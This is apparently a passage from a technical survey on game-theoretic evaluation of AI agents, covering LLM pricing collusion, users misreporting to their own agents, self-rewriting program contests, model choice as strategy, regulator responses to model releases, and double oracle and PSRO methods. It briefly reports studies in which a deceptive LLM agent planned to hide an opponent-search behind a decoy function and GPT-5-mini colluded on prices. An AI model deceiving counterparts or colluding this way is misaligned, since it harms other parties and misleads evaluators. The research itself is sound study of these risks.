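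For language models, the representation is text, made up of a record of past prices and the model's own notes. The update rule is the model together with a fixed set of instructions. The researchers tested six set-ups of GPT-5-mini in games of 50 rounds with four prices. With no earlier history and no advice on strategy, the model earned 0.23 against a copy of itself, which is close to the competitive level. When it started with a record of games against a robustly colluding Q-learner, it earned 0.30. This set-up and one that started with a record of games against tit-for-tat formed the equilibria. A test of GPT-5-mini with an empty history would therefore have missed the collusion, even though the model's weights were the same throughout.

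### Misinforming one's own agent

*How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent* (Kolumbus and Nisan, 2021) models a game between users of learning agents. Each user reports private information, such as production costs, to an agent that then plays repeatedly on the user's behalf. The agents minimise regret, which means that in the long run each does about as well as it could have done with any single fixed action. A user may do better by misinforming her own agent, even though it pursues whatever goal she reports. The other agent learns from how hers plays, so misinforming hers can change the other's behaviour.

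Suppose two firms sell at a price of 1 − q₁ − q₂, where q₁ and q₂ are their outputs, and each unit costs them 1/2 to make. If both users report their costs honestly, each agent learns to produce 1/6 and each firm earns 1/36. If only the first user misreports, giving a cost of 3/8, her agent produces 1/4, the other agent cuts its output to 1/8, and she earns 1/32. When both users misreport strategically, both report 2/5, both agents produce 1/5, and each firm earns only 1/50.

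These profits match Fershtman and Judd's formulas for firms that hire managers, because understating a cost works like paying a manager a bonus for each unit. Unlike the bonus, the false report does not have to be visible, because the other agent reacts to the resulting output. A hidden instruction can therefore work as a commitment against an opponent that learns, as long as the user does not change it.

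In auctions, the incentive to misreport depends on the format. *Auctions between Regret-Minimizing Agents* (Kolumbus and Nisan, 2021) starts with the second-price auction, in which the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. People who bid for themselves in this format can't gain by misstating their values. The paper simulates two agents that bid for users and learn by gradually favouring bids that would have done well. One user values the item at 1 and the other at 0.5. The first user's agent soon wins every time, so the second user's agent earns nothing from any bid between 0 and 0.5, and its bids spread out over that range. The winner therefore pays only about 0.27 on average.

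This gives some users a reason to exaggerate. A user who values the item at 0.4 and faces a rival who values it at 0.5 gains nothing by reporting honestly. If she tells her agent the item is worth 1, the agent wins every time at an average price of about 0.27, and she gains about 0.13 per auction.

In a first-price auction, the winner pays its own bid. If the stronger agent bids too low, the weaker one can profitably outbid it, so the price rises to about the weaker user's value. Kolumbus and Nisan prove this for a broad class of learning algorithms, provided the distribution of bids settles down. Users then face the same prices as human bidders in a second-price auction, so they do best by telling their agents their true values.

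| Auction format | Can a user gain by misinforming her agent? |
|---|---|
| Second-price, one item | Yes, by exaggerating her value |
| Generalised second-price, several advertising slots | Yes |
| First-price, one item | No |
| Generalised first-price, two advertising slots | Yes, and in equilibrium one user exaggerates while the other understates |

In the last of these formats, the two users keep 89% of the total value when they misreport strategically, and the auctioneer gets 11%. The auctioneer gets 31% when they report honestly. An evaluator who gives every agent its user's true value would miss this difference. Checking the agents' regret would not reveal it either, because each agent does well when measured against the value its user reported.

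### Language models that rewrite their programs

A language model can replace an entire program between matches. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) let two models write programs that can read each other's code, as in program equilibrium. They first tested whether models understand such programs by giving them the code of 239 strategies for the Prisoner's Dilemma and asking whether each strategy would cooperate for ten rounds with an opponent that always cooperates. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88% of the time, and 84% of the time after the researchers replaced nearly all the names in the code with random strings.

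In the main experiment, copies of the model Kimi K2 wrote programs to play ten successive matches of the Prisoner's Dilemma, each ten rounds long. Before each rewrite, the model saw the opponent's previous program and the results so far. The new program could read the opponent's current code during the match. Each copy had one of three objectives: to maximise its score, to do so cooperatively without deception, or to do so with deception where useful. The study also used a second game, in which players collect coins on a grid and can hurt each other by taking coins of the other's colour.

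All types of agents generally scored best against cooperative opponents. The other two types exploited cooperative agents to some extent, but the losses were moderate. Deceptive agents tried to exploit their opponents most often but did not score much higher than them. In one coin game, a deceptive agent planned to hide a search of its opponent's likely next moves behind a function that looked like a simple rule. The finished program included the search but not the decoy function.

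The programs relied on reading each other's code much more in the first match than in later ones. By then, each model had seen its opponent's earlier programs and could write a response in advance. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the programs also became simpler as the models settled on variants of tit-for-tat. A test limited to the first match would have made reading code look more important than it was in later matches.

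Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner report a specific cooperation rate only for a separate test without rewriting. In that test, copies of DeepSeek-V3 independently wrote programs that were supposed to cooperate with similar programs. The programs cooperated in 85.5% of moves, and in 305 of the 306 cases where both sides had cooperated in the previous round. This suggests that programs can cooperate without identical code. But the prompt also recommended cooperating at first and suggested tit-for-tat as a fallback, so two such programs could cooperate without recognising any similarity.

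The researchers then used the average payoffs to model a population in which types with above-average scores become more common. In the coin game, agents that simply maximised their scores took over whatever the starting mixture was. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a population of cooperative agents and a population of deceptive agents were both stable, so the starting mixture determined which type won.

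### Do rankings last as agents edit their code?

In *CodeClash*, Yang, Lieret and colleagues (2025) had eight language models edit programs for six competitive games, including poker and a simulated tank battle. Each pair of models played ten tournaments of 15 rounds in every game. Between rounds, a model could take up to 30 steps to study the match records and change its code. It kept nothing from earlier rounds except what it had saved in its files.

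Claude Sonnet 4.5 came first overall with a rating of 1389, ahead of GPT-5 with 1360. But Claude's win rate rose over the rounds while GPT-5's fell, so GPT-5 would have done better compared with Claude in a shorter tournament. Each rating covers 15 successive versions of a model's code and does not show whether the model's win rate was rising or falling.

Within a tournament, the same model usually kept winning. In two-player matches of Core War, a game between programs that share a computer's memory, the winner changed from one round to the next only 18.2% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 won 71% of all rounds but less than a third of those that followed a loss. Yang and colleagues attribute the drop to poor adaptation. Part of it would occur anyway, because an opponent that has just won is more likely to have a good program.

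The way the models edited their code gives more direct evidence. In more than 65% of rounds, the models outside the Claude family made edits that neither their analysis nor their tests supported. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tested its changes in 56% of rounds, while o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did so in only about a fifth. These were 2025 models, and newer ones may revise their code more carefully.

In another experiment, the models could read their opponent's code from the previous round. GPT-5 opened that code in only 12.8% of rounds, but its win rate rose by 7.8 percentage points. Claude opened it in 99.3% of rounds, and its win rate fell by 1.8 points. With ten tournaments per pair, changes of this size could be due to chance, but they give no sign that access to the code helps the models that read it most.

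*CATArena* (Fu, Ding and colleagues, 2026) scores initial skill and improvement separately. Agents write programs for four competitive games and two optimisation tasks, then revise them over three more rounds. Between rounds, they see the match records, the rankings and everyone else's code. The first score is an agent's performance in round one. For the second, the researchers play every version of every agent's program against all the others, average each version's results, and measure how steeply an agent's average rises or falls over the rounds. With six agents and four rounds, this takes 276 pairings among 24 programs, compared with 15 for the first versions alone.

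The two scores are only weakly related. In the board game Gomoku, for example:

| Agent | First-round win rate | Change per round |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | 0.88 | +0.030 |
| Qwen3 | 0.85 | −0.196 |
| GPT | 0.48 | +0.012 |
| Gemini | 0.25 | +0.156 |

Claude and Qwen3 look almost equal after the first round, but Qwen3's later programs are much worse. On an optimisation task, the same model rose from near the bottom to the top group as its score increased from 0.10 to 0.43. When Fu and colleagues extended Gomoku and the optimisation task to seven rounds, agents often overtook each other in early rounds but rarely in later ones.

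The information that agents receive between rounds can also change their ranking. In Gomoku, when agents saw only their own records, Claude's average score fell from 0.81 to 0.52 in the second round and Gemini's rose from 0.23 to 0.79, which put Gemini ahead. When they could also see other agents' code, Claude's score rose to 0.95 and Gemini's fell to 0.12. Each figure comes from a single rewrite, so some of these changes may be luck.

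### Learning rules as strategies

Game theorists can treat a learning rule as a strategy and ask whether a player would gain by switching to another. Brafman and Tennenholtz do this in *Efficient Learning Equilibrium* (2004) for players who do not know the payoffs at the start. They look for a set of learning rules with which each player soon earns about as much as in a Nash equilibrium, provided everyone follows them. If one player switches to any other rule, any advantage from switching must soon become negligible. "Soon" means within a number of rounds that grows no faster than a polynomial in the size of the game and the precision required.

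The proposed solution is for the players to try every combination of actions, learn the payoffs, and then play an equilibrium. If a player departs from this plan, the others keep its payoff as low as they can. In a variant, the players aim for the highest total payoff instead. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, they would try all four combinations, then cooperate, and defect forever if anyone deviated. A player who defects early gains 2 points once and loses 2 in every later round. Defecting only in the last round avoids the punishment, but the gain of 2 points averages 2/T per round over T rounds, which is less than 0.01 when there are more than 200 rounds.

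The rewriting agents in the first example stopped cooperating because they pursued this small gain after every match. Two agents that ignored gains below a suitable threshold could have kept cooperating. Whether self-modifying agents can keep cooperating therefore depends on how they decide to rewrite themselves, even if their first programs are identical.

The theory requires each player to observe the others' actions and payoffs. Brafman and Tennenholtz show that without this information, an efficient learning equilibrium may not exist. For example, a bidder who learns only whether it won an auction may not be able to tell whether a rival has deviated. The players must also interact long enough that punishment outweighs the gain from deviating.

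In this theory, a learning rule specifies a player's next action after every possible history, and the player chooses the rule once, at the start. So if an agent rewrites its code by a fixed procedure that uses only the record of play, its first version and that procedure together form one learning rule, however much the later programs differ. The procedure may also rewrite parts of itself, as long as the original version determines how. A language model with fixed weights, instructions and tools meets this condition, apart from some randomness in its output.

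The condition fails if a developer installs a new model between matches, or if a user changes the agent's instructions for reasons unrelated to the game, because the next version then depends on something outside the record of play. An evaluator can add the developer or user as another player, as Kolumbus and Nisan do with users, but must then assume something about how that person chooses. If the agent can acquire new tools or appoint new sub-agents, the original set of actions also may not include everything its later versions can do.

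If the rule is fixed, an evaluator can test it by restarting the agent from its first version many times. Each complete run is then one independent sample, but the rounds within a run are not independent of each other. Yang and colleagues found that in most of their games one model tended to win nearly all the rounds of a tournament. Ten tournaments between two models in one game contain 150 rounds. If those rounds were independent, Hoeffding's inequality would put the measured win rate within about 11 percentage points of its true value, with 95% confidence. With ten independent tournaments, the margin for the share of tournaments won is about 43 points. Fu and colleagues ran their main experiment from start to finish only once because of the cost, but they repeated the first two rounds four times and got similar rankings.

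## Can a new delegate change the result without being used?

When a developer releases a new language model, anyone who needs an AI agent has one more delegate to choose from. The release can change everyone's payoffs even if nobody chooses the new model, because someone else, such as a regulator or the owner of a trading platform, may set the rules of the market. That party may change the rules because of what people would do with the model.

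Choosing a model is partly choosing a strategy. *Choosing LLMs for Strategic Agent Interactions* tested ten models in the game of Chicken, where each player either dares or gives way and both do badly if both dare. Granite 4.1 8B dared in 96% of rounds, while the 3B and 30B versions never did. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) similarly argues that a principal can choose how patiently her agent bargains, even though she can't change how much she loses from a delay.

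### The agent-design game

Madmon and Tennenholtz (2026), in *Agentic AI Design Should be Mediated to Promote Social Welfare*, model this choice as a meta-game between principals, who each pick their agent's model, prompt and tools. In their main example, two principals bargain over a contract. Each chooses a strong, expensive model or a cheap one, and principal 2 can also give her agent a tool that looks up market prices. Principal 1's payoff comes first:

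| Principal 2's agent | Principal 1 uses the strong model | Principal 1 uses the cheap model |
|---|---|---|
| **Strong model, no tool** | 3.91, 4.23 | 4.84, 2.24 |
| **Cheap model, no tool** | 3.41, 4.81 | 4.62, 3.85 |
| **Strong model, tool** | 2.82, 4.64 | 4.05, 2.36 |
| **Cheap model, tool** | 2.51, 5.04 | 3.90, 3.90 |

Principal 1 earns more with the cheap model in every row. Principal 2's best response is the cheap model with the tool, which earns her 3.90 instead of 3.85 without it. In the only equilibrium, each principal earns 3.90, for a total of 7.80. Each would earn more if both used strong models and no tool.

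With two cheap models, the tool adds 0.24 to the value of the contract but costs 0.91 to use, so it wastes 0.67. Principal 2 uses it anyway because it raises her share of the contract's value from 45% to about 53%.

If the platform bans the tool, only the first two rows remain. Both principals still choose the cheap model, and they earn 4.62 and 3.85. The total rises to 8.47, although principal 2 loses 0.05. A charge slightly above 0.05 for using the tool would also make her give it up. Madmon and Tennenholtz treat a ban as the extreme case of such a charge.

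### Thirteen models and a regulator

Principal 2 uses the tool in equilibrium, so banning it unsurprisingly changes the result. In *Sequential LLM Release Facilitates Manipulation in Regulated Markets* (2026, revised in August), Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart use existing records of matches between language models to look for cases in which an unused model has an effect.

Shapira, Madmon and colleagues (2024), in *GLEE*, had 13 models play about 80,000 two-player games, in which the models made 587,000 decisions. The games cover 1,320 configurations, which differ in their rules and in details such as the amount of money at stake. The release study groups the configurations into "markets" that share the same rules:

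| Game | What the players do | Rules that define a market | Markets | Average games per pair of models in each market |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bargaining | Divide a sum that may lose value with delay | Whether players know each other's cost of delay, whether they can send messages, and whether there is a 12-round limit | 8 | 25 |
| Negotiation | Haggle over the price of a product | Whether players know each other's valuation, whether they can send messages, and whether they have 1 round, 10 rounds or no known limit | 12 | 16 |
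| Persuasion | A seller who knows a product's quality advises a buyer | Whether the seller knows what a good product is worth to the buyer, whether advice is free text or a simple signal, and whether the buyer thinks ahead | 8 | 10 |

The rules affect how well the players do. Shapira and colleagues found that bargaining outcomes were less efficient and less fair when players knew each other's cost of delay, while negotiation outcomes were more efficient and fairer when players knew each other's valuation. They also found that no model was best overall, because a model's results depended strongly on which model it faced.

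For each market, Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart build a payoff table with 13 rows and 13 columns. The rows are the models that the first principal, Alice, can choose, and the columns are those that the second, Bob, can choose. Each entry gives their average payoffs from the recorded games between that pair of models. Two other tables give the average fairness and efficiency of the outcomes.

The regulator chooses the market, and Alice and Bob then choose their models. To predict their choices, the researchers keep only the rows and columns for the models that are available and compute the Nash equilibria. The regulator picks the market whose equilibria score highest on average for fairness or for efficiency, whichever is its goal. In bargaining, the fairness of a deal that gives Alice a share p is

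1 − 4(p − 1/2)²,

so an equal split scores 1 and a deal that gives one side everything scores 0.

To simulate a release, the researchers start with a set of at least two models, add one and repeat the whole calculation. Any given model can be added to 4,083 such sets, so the 13 models give 53,079 simulated releases for each combination of game and regulatory goal.

### The "Poisoned Apple" effect

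In one bargaining example, Alice and Bob can each use Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.1 405B or Llama 3.3 70B. The regulator, which wants the fairest outcome, allows messages, limits bargaining to 12 rounds and keeps each side's cost of delay private. Alice then introduces Gemini 1.5 Pro, which Bob can use too.

| | Alice's model | Bob's model | Alice's payoff | Bob's payoff | Fairness |
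|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Before the release** | Llama 3.3 70B | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.49 | 0.50 | 1.000 |
| **After it, under the old rules** | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.51 | 0.40 | 0.976 |
| **After it, under the new rules** | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.52 | 0.46 | 0.990 |

If the regulator kept the old rules, Alice would switch to the new model and fairness would fall to 0.976. If the regulator instead lets the players know each other's cost of delay, neither principal wants Gemini 1.5 Pro, and fairness is 0.990. The regulator had no reason to choose these rules earlier, because the original ones gave perfect fairness (1.000).

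The middle row describes a market that nobody observes because the regulator avoids it. Yet it explains why Alice ends up with 0.52 instead of 0.49 and Bob with 0.46 instead of 0.50. Keeping the old rules would have left Bob with only 0.40, so the new rules recover part of what he would have lost to the new model. Someone who saw only the first and last rows might wrongly blame the new rules for his loss.

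Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart call this the Poisoned Apple effect. They count a new model's release as an example if the regulator changes the market, one principal gains while the other loses, and neither uses the model in the resulting equilibria. Many releases moved the two principals' payoffs in opposite directions, and up to about 30% of those shifts met this definition.

The rules that were best for the regulator changed much more often than that, after 43% to 53% of releases. An evaluator who tests a new model only under the current rules may therefore be using rules that the regulator would replace after the model's release.

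### Restricting the available models

The effect became more common when the researchers let a regulator ban one model. In bargaining judged by fairness, for example, its rate rose from 25.0% to 40.6%.

One reason is that the regulator may have used its ban before the release. Suppose it has banned model X. When model Y arrives, the regulator can ban Y only by letting X back in, and other rules may then work better. Y's release has then changed the market even though nobody uses Y. The rate eventually falls as the number of permitted bans grows, because the regulator can ban the new model without lifting earlier bans.

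With the same models available, being able to ban one can't lower the regulator's own score, because the regulator can always choose not to ban it. But when a new model arrives, the best combination of rules and bans can change, and one principal may be worse off as a result.

Madmon and Tennenholtz also studied restrictions using the bargaining records from GLEE. They averaged the payoffs for each pair of models across all the bargaining markets. When the principals could choose any of the 13 models, Alice chose Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Bob chose Claude 3.7 Sonnet in equilibrium. When the platform allowed only Gemini models other than Gemini 1.5 Flash, the total payoff rose by about 11%. Allowing Gemini 1.5 Flash as well created a second equilibrium, in which both principals used it and the total payoff was lower than with no restriction.

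The 11% figure needs some caution. The unrestricted payoffs in this analysis add up to only about 0.073, while those in the Poisoned Apple example, from the same benchmark, add up to 0.99, so the two analyses must measure payoffs on different scales. If the scales have different zero points, the same improvement would be a different percentage on each.

Madmon and Tennenholtz also let the platform recommend pairs of models and pay principals small rewards for following the recommendations. This raised the total payoff by about 30%, and the rewards amounted to about a third of that gain. The platform kept all 13 models available, but it needed to know the payoff table to decide what to recommend and how much to pay.

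### How reliable are the percentages?

The Poisoned Apple example shows clearly how an unused model can change the result. The evidence on how often this happens is much weaker, partly because each entry in the payoff tables comes from few games. If payoffs in individual bargaining games had a standard deviation of only 0.1, the average over 25 games would have a 95% margin of error of about 0.04, which is as large as Bob's loss in the example. In five other games, *Choosing LLMs for Strategic Agent Interactions* found that the share of differences between models it could detect kept rising until about 150 runs.

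The averages may also differ because some pairs of models faced easier conditions than others. Each bargaining market contains 48 configurations, with different costs of delay and amounts of money. A pair played about 25 games in each market, so it met at most about half of the configurations. Shapira and colleagues warn that raw results are not directly comparable for this reason, and they adjust for the configuration in their own analysis. The release study uses the raw averages within each market.

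Errors of this kind could make the best rules appear to change more often than they do. If all eight bargaining markets were equally fair, their estimated scores would still differ by chance. The simulated regulator would pick the market with the highest score, and a new model could easily change which market that was.

All 53,079 releases reuse the same few tables, so averaging over them does not remove these errors. Each pair of models is available after 15,358 of the releases, so a mistake in one entry can affect more than a quarter of the total.

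It is also hard to predict the outcome when a market has several equilibria. Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart average the payoffs across all the equilibria that their solver returns. In a game from Madmon and Tennenholtz, two principals choose whether their agents communicate in free text or in a structured format. They earn 5 and 3 if both choose free text, 3 and 5 if both choose the structured format, and −2 each if the formats differ. Both matching choices are equilibria, and in a third equilibrium both principals randomise and earn about 0.92 each. The average over the three is 2.97 each, so a regulator who planned for it would be planning for payoffs that no equilibrium produces.

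The study also assumes that principals find an equilibrium. *Choosing LLMs for Strategic Agent Interactions* tested methods that use the results of earlier rounds to learn which model to choose. In a game between two competing firms, the best method averaged 47.7 out of 100 against fixed opponents, on a score that combines payoffs and running costs. A selector that knew the opponent's model and had all the results in advance scored 80.7. Real principals may therefore be slow to respond to a release, or may never find the best response.

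The simulated regulator, by contrast, knows every payoff table and can change the rules immediately and at no cost. Its choice can also depend on how the researchers define fairness. The release study scores fairness as 0 when bargaining ends without agreement, while the original benchmark scores it as 1 because both sides get the same amount.

The analysis covers two principals and a closed list of 13 models, the newest from early 2025. With more principals or newer models, the effect could be more or less common. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* found that some bargaining patterns recurred across about three generations of models, but that results specific to one model changed with its capability. The Poisoned Apple rates depend on detailed comparisons between particular models, so they probably change with capability too.

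The researchers also did not observe the effect of an actual release, because they only hid some models from the table and then put them back. A direct test would need a working market in which a new model became available partway through. Anthropic's *Project Deal* suggests such a market is feasible. For one week, the company ran a classified-ads marketplace for employees in its San Francisco office, with AI agents acting for both buyers and sellers. Repeating this with a new model and adjustable rules would show whether people and market operators respond as assumed in the simulation.

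### Which unused strategies can an evaluator drop?

Evaluators can run fewer matches if they drop some strategies. In some games, they can safely drop any strategy that nobody plays in equilibrium. *Nash Equilibria of Rock Paper Scissors Variants* (2024) proves this for games in which every move either beats or loses to every other move. Each of these games has exactly one equilibrium, which stays the same when moves that aren't played in it are removed.

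This does not hold in general-sum games, even when the rules stay the same. Suppose that in the choice of formats, principal 1 can also send an agent that exploits structured messages but handles free text badly:

| | Other uses free text | Other uses structured format |
|---|---|---|
| **Free text** | 5, 3 | −2, −2 |
| **Structured format** | −2, −2 | 3, 5 |
| **Exploiting agent** | 0, 2 | 4, 0 |

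Principal 1 now has no reason to choose the structured format, because the exploiting agent earns more in both columns. Once principal 2 realises this, she does best with free text whichever remaining option principal 1 chooses. Principal 1 then chooses free text too, earning 5 while principal 2 earns 3. This is the only equilibrium, and neither principal uses the exploiting agent. But if an evaluator deletes that agent because it goes unused, the equilibrium with payoffs of 3 and 5 comes back.

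Removing unused strategies can leave only an unreasonable equilibrium. *On Sustainable Equilibria* (2020) gives a game with an equilibrium in dominated strategies, where each player has an alternative that is never worse and sometimes better. The alternatives do equally well against that equilibrium but are not used in it. If an evaluator removes them for being unused, that equilibrium is the only one left.

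An evaluator can avoid these mistakes with a stricter test, which allows dropping a strategy only if it is not a best response to anything the other player might do, including randomising. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (2024) states the standard result that dropping such a strategy does not change the Nash equilibria. The exploiting agent cannot be dropped under this test because it is the best response to the structured format. When payoffs are estimated, the evaluator also has to allow for error. Areyan Viqueria and colleagues remove a strategy only when another beats it by a sufficient margin, then repeat the test on the remaining strategies.

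When someone can change the rules, a model has to meet this test in every market they might choose. In the bargaining example, Gemini 1.5 Pro was Alice's best choice under the old rules but went unused under the new ones. An evaluator who dropped the model after studying only the new market would wrongly predict that the regulator could restore the payoffs of 0.49 and 0.50 by returning to the old rules.

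Checking every market takes many games. Adding a fourteenth model to the bargaining tables creates 27 new pairings in each of eight markets, or 216 in all. That requires 5,400 games at 25 per pairing, or 32,400 at 150 per pairing.

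## Can a growing population of strategies fill the gaps in the pool?

People chose the strategies in all the payoff tables discussed so far, whether bidding rules, tournament entries or language models. An evaluator can also let a search procedure choose them. The procedure solves the table, looks for a strategy that does better against the solution, adds it to the table and repeats. How many opponents missing from the original pool it finds depends on how good the search is and which moves it can try.

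### The double oracle algorithm

McMahan, Gordon and Blum (2003), in *Planning in the Presence of Cost Functions Controlled by an Adversary*, describe the double oracle algorithm for a robot that has to cross a building and tries to stay out of view, while an adversary places sensors to watch it for as long as possible. Each side has an oracle, which is a procedure that finds a best response. The robot's oracle computes the best route given the likely sensor positions, and the adversary's oracle compares every possible placement.

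The algorithm has four steps:

1. Give each player one arbitrary strategy.
2. Find an equilibrium of the restricted game that contains only the strategies found so far.
3. For each player, search the full game for a best response to the other player's equilibrium strategy.
4. Add any best response that is new and go back to step 2. If neither is new, stop.

In Rock, Paper, Scissors, with 1 point for a win and −1 for a loss, the search takes three rounds if both players start with rock:

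| Round | Strategies in the restricted game | Equilibrium | Best response in the full game | Gain from switching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rock | Both play rock | Paper | 1 |
| 2 | Rock, paper | Both play paper | Scissors | 1 |
| 3 | Rock, paper, scissors | Each move with probability 1/3 | Nothing better | 0 |

If the game is finite and the oracles are exact, the algorithm always ends at an equilibrium of the full game. It must stop because every round before the last adds at least one strategy, and there are only finitely many. When it stops, each player's best response is already in the restricted game. Nobody can gain by switching within the restricted game, so nobody can gain by switching to any strategy in the full game.

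McMahan and colleagues prove this for zero-sum games, but Wellman and colleagues note that the method also applies to general-sum games without modification. There it finds one equilibrium and may miss others. In a zero-sum game, the evaluator can also stop early with a known margin of error, because the two best responses give upper and lower bounds on the game's value.

The double oracle algorithm can be much faster than solving the whole game directly. On one map with 328 possible sensor placements, it finished after 47 rounds, so its final table contained fewer than 50 of those placements. On the largest map for which McMahan and colleagues timed both methods, it took 18 seconds, while the direct method took 8,713 seconds, partly because it ran short of memory.

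A finite game can have far too many strategies to try. In the ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma, a strategy must specify a move for every possible sequence of the opponent's earlier moves. There are 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 512 = 1,023 such sequences, so there are 2¹⁰²³ deterministic strategies, a number with 308 digits.

If the double oracle algorithm starts from tit-for-tat, it may have to add only ten of these rules. As with the two rewriting agents described earlier, each new rule starts defecting one round sooner, until both players always defect. This assumes that the oracle returns a variant of tit-for-tat whenever several responses are equally good. A player can gain exactly 2 points by switching in each of the algorithm's first ten iterations, and nothing in the eleventh. An evaluator who tracked only this gain would see no progress until the search was over.

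### A game in which the search never ends

Suppose two players each name a positive whole number, and the higher number wins 1 point from the lower. If both start with the number 1 and the oracle always returns the next number up, the search goes like this:

| Round | Numbers in the restricted game | Equilibrium | Regret in the restricted game | Regret in the full game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Both name 1 | 0 | 1 |
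| 2 | 1 and 2 | Both name 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 to 3 | Both name 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 1 to 1,000 | Both name 1,000 | 0 | 1 |

Regret in the full game stays at 1 however long the search runs, even though every restricted game has a solution with zero regret and the oracle is exact. Randomising doesn't help, because 1,001 beats every mixture of the first thousand numbers. The full game has no equilibrium, since a high enough number beats any mixture almost every time.

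If the rules cap the numbers at one million, the game is finite and the algorithm must stop. It needs 999,999 additions if the oracle always returns the next number up, but only one if the oracle returns the highest number allowed. Both oracles return exact best responses. Until the search reaches the cap, the evaluator sees the same results as in the uncapped game.

Some games with infinitely many strategies don't have the number game's problem. But a contest between agents that rewrite themselves could have it if a slightly longer program can always beat the current one.

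### Learned best responses

*A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) extended the algorithm to games too large for exact search. In the resulting method, policy-space response oracles (PSRO), each strategy is a policy, usually a neural network that turns observations into actions.

Each player starts with one policy, which moves at random. In every round, a procedure called the meta-strategy solver assigns a probability to each policy found so far. Each player then trains a new policy by reinforcement learning against opponents drawn with those probabilities. The opponents stay fixed during training, so the learner faces an ordinary single-agent problem. The simulator then plays the new policies against the existing ones to fill in the missing payoffs.

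The choice of solver determines what the new policy learns to beat, and several older methods are special cases:

| Opponents that the new policy trains against | Resulting method | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Only the latest policy | Self-play | Can go round in circles, as from rock to paper to scissors and back |
| All earlier policies equally | Fictitious play | May keep producing the same response |
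| An equilibrium of the empirical game | Double oracle | May train only for the few opponents in that equilibrium |
| A mixture that gives every policy some minimum probability | Projected replicator dynamics | Spends some training on weak opponents |

Lanctot and colleagues prefer the broader mixtures because they want policies that also work against opponents outside the current equilibrium. The convergence argument for double oracle applies here only if the solver finds equilibria, the payoffs are exact and the learner finds true best responses.

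### Which opponents should the next strategy face?

Wellman and colleagues call the choice of which strategies to add, and in what order, the strategy exploration problem. Wang, Ma and Wellman illustrate it with a symmetric zero-sum game that has three strategies. The table gives the row player's payoff:

| | Other plays A | Other plays B | Other plays C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 0 | −0.1 | −3 |
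| **B** | 0.1 | 0 | 2 |
| **C** | 3 | −2 | 0 |

In equilibrium, both players use B. Starting from A, double oracle first adds C, which earns 3 against A. Both players then use C in the restricted game. The best response to C is B, and adding it completes the search.

Fictitious play also adds C first. It then responds to an equal mixture of A and C, against which C earns 1.5 and B only 1.05, so it produces C again and adds no new strategy. C now counts twice, so the mixture becomes one-third A and two-thirds C, and the best response to that is B. Fictitious play therefore reaches the equilibrium strategy one round later than double oracle.

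Someone who compared the two methods before either had found B might still think that fictitious play was ahead. At that point both have found A and C, but the amount a player could gain by switching depends on how the two are mixed:

| Mixture that both players use | Gain from a best response |
|---|---|
| Only C, the equilibrium of the restricted game | 2.00 |
| Half A, half C | 1.50 |
| One-third A, two-thirds C | 1.37 |
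| 41% A, 59% C | 1.22 |

If researchers score double oracle by its equilibrium and fictitious play by its own mixtures, fictitious play seems to do better even when both have the same strategies. It even seems to improve from 1.50 to 1.37 in a round that added no strategies.

The last row is the mixture with the least regret in the full game, which researchers call the minimum-regret constrained profile (MRCP). Its regret, introduced earlier as a measure of a strategy set, does not depend on how a particular method mixes the strategies. It is zero exactly when the set contains everything needed for an equilibrium of the full game. In the number game, it stays at 1 for each player no matter how many numbers the search adds.

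Wang, Ma and Wellman found that several published comparisons had scored each method by its own mixture. When they did the same in Leduc poker, a simplified game with six cards, projected replicator dynamics seemed clearly better than double oracle. The two methods differed little when both were scored by their equilibria. When both were scored by their replicator mixtures, the replicator method was better in later rounds, but by less than the first comparison suggested. They recommend scoring every method with the same solver, preferably the one that finds the lowest regret.

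Measuring regret only within a pool of generated strategies takes less computation, but it can also rank the methods in the wrong order. When Wang, Ma and Wellman tried it in Leduc poker with 1,350 strategies per player, fictitious play had higher regret than the other methods in the full game but lower regret in the pool. A large pool of generated opponents can therefore favour one method over another, just as a small hand-picked pool can.

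Another option is to respond to the MRCP in every round, but Wellman and colleagues report that this may do worse than other approaches. A compromise between the MRCP and the equilibrium of the restricted game seems more reliable.

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Global Policy-Space Response Oracles for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games*, prove that every solver that uses only payoffs between strategies already in the population does badly on some games. For any such solver and any number N, there is a zero-sum game with N strategies per player in which PSRO either never reaches an equilibrium or has to add every strategy first, even with exact best responses. Some of these games have an equilibrium in which each player uses a single strategy. Another solver could reach it within three additions, but it would need payoffs from the full game.

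Their own method, Global PSRO, gets some of this information by training several candidate responses to different mixtures. For each candidate, it estimates how exploitable the best mixture would be if the candidate joined the population. It adds the candidate with the lowest estimate, along with the opponent it trained to make that estimate.

Zhang and colleagues tested the method on Goofspiel, a bidding card game. In the 13-card version, after 154 million steps of play, its estimated exploitability was 0.046, compared with 0.193 for PSRO with the usual equilibrium solver and 0.132 for the best of the other methods. These estimates rely on learned opponents, so the true values could be higher. In Kuhn poker, a much smaller game, the usual solver did about as well or slightly better. The method is limited to two-player zero-sum games for now, because its measure of a population's quality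 is harder to compute in other games.

### When the search finds nothing

With an exact oracle, failing to find a better strategy proves that the current profile is an equilibrium. With a learned oracle, it may only mean that the learner failed. In general,

true regret = gain that the oracle found + further gain that it missed.

An evaluator can play more matches to measure the gain that the oracle found. The gain that the oracle missed is zero if the oracle is an exact shortest-path algorithm, but unknown if it is a neural network that has trained for a week.

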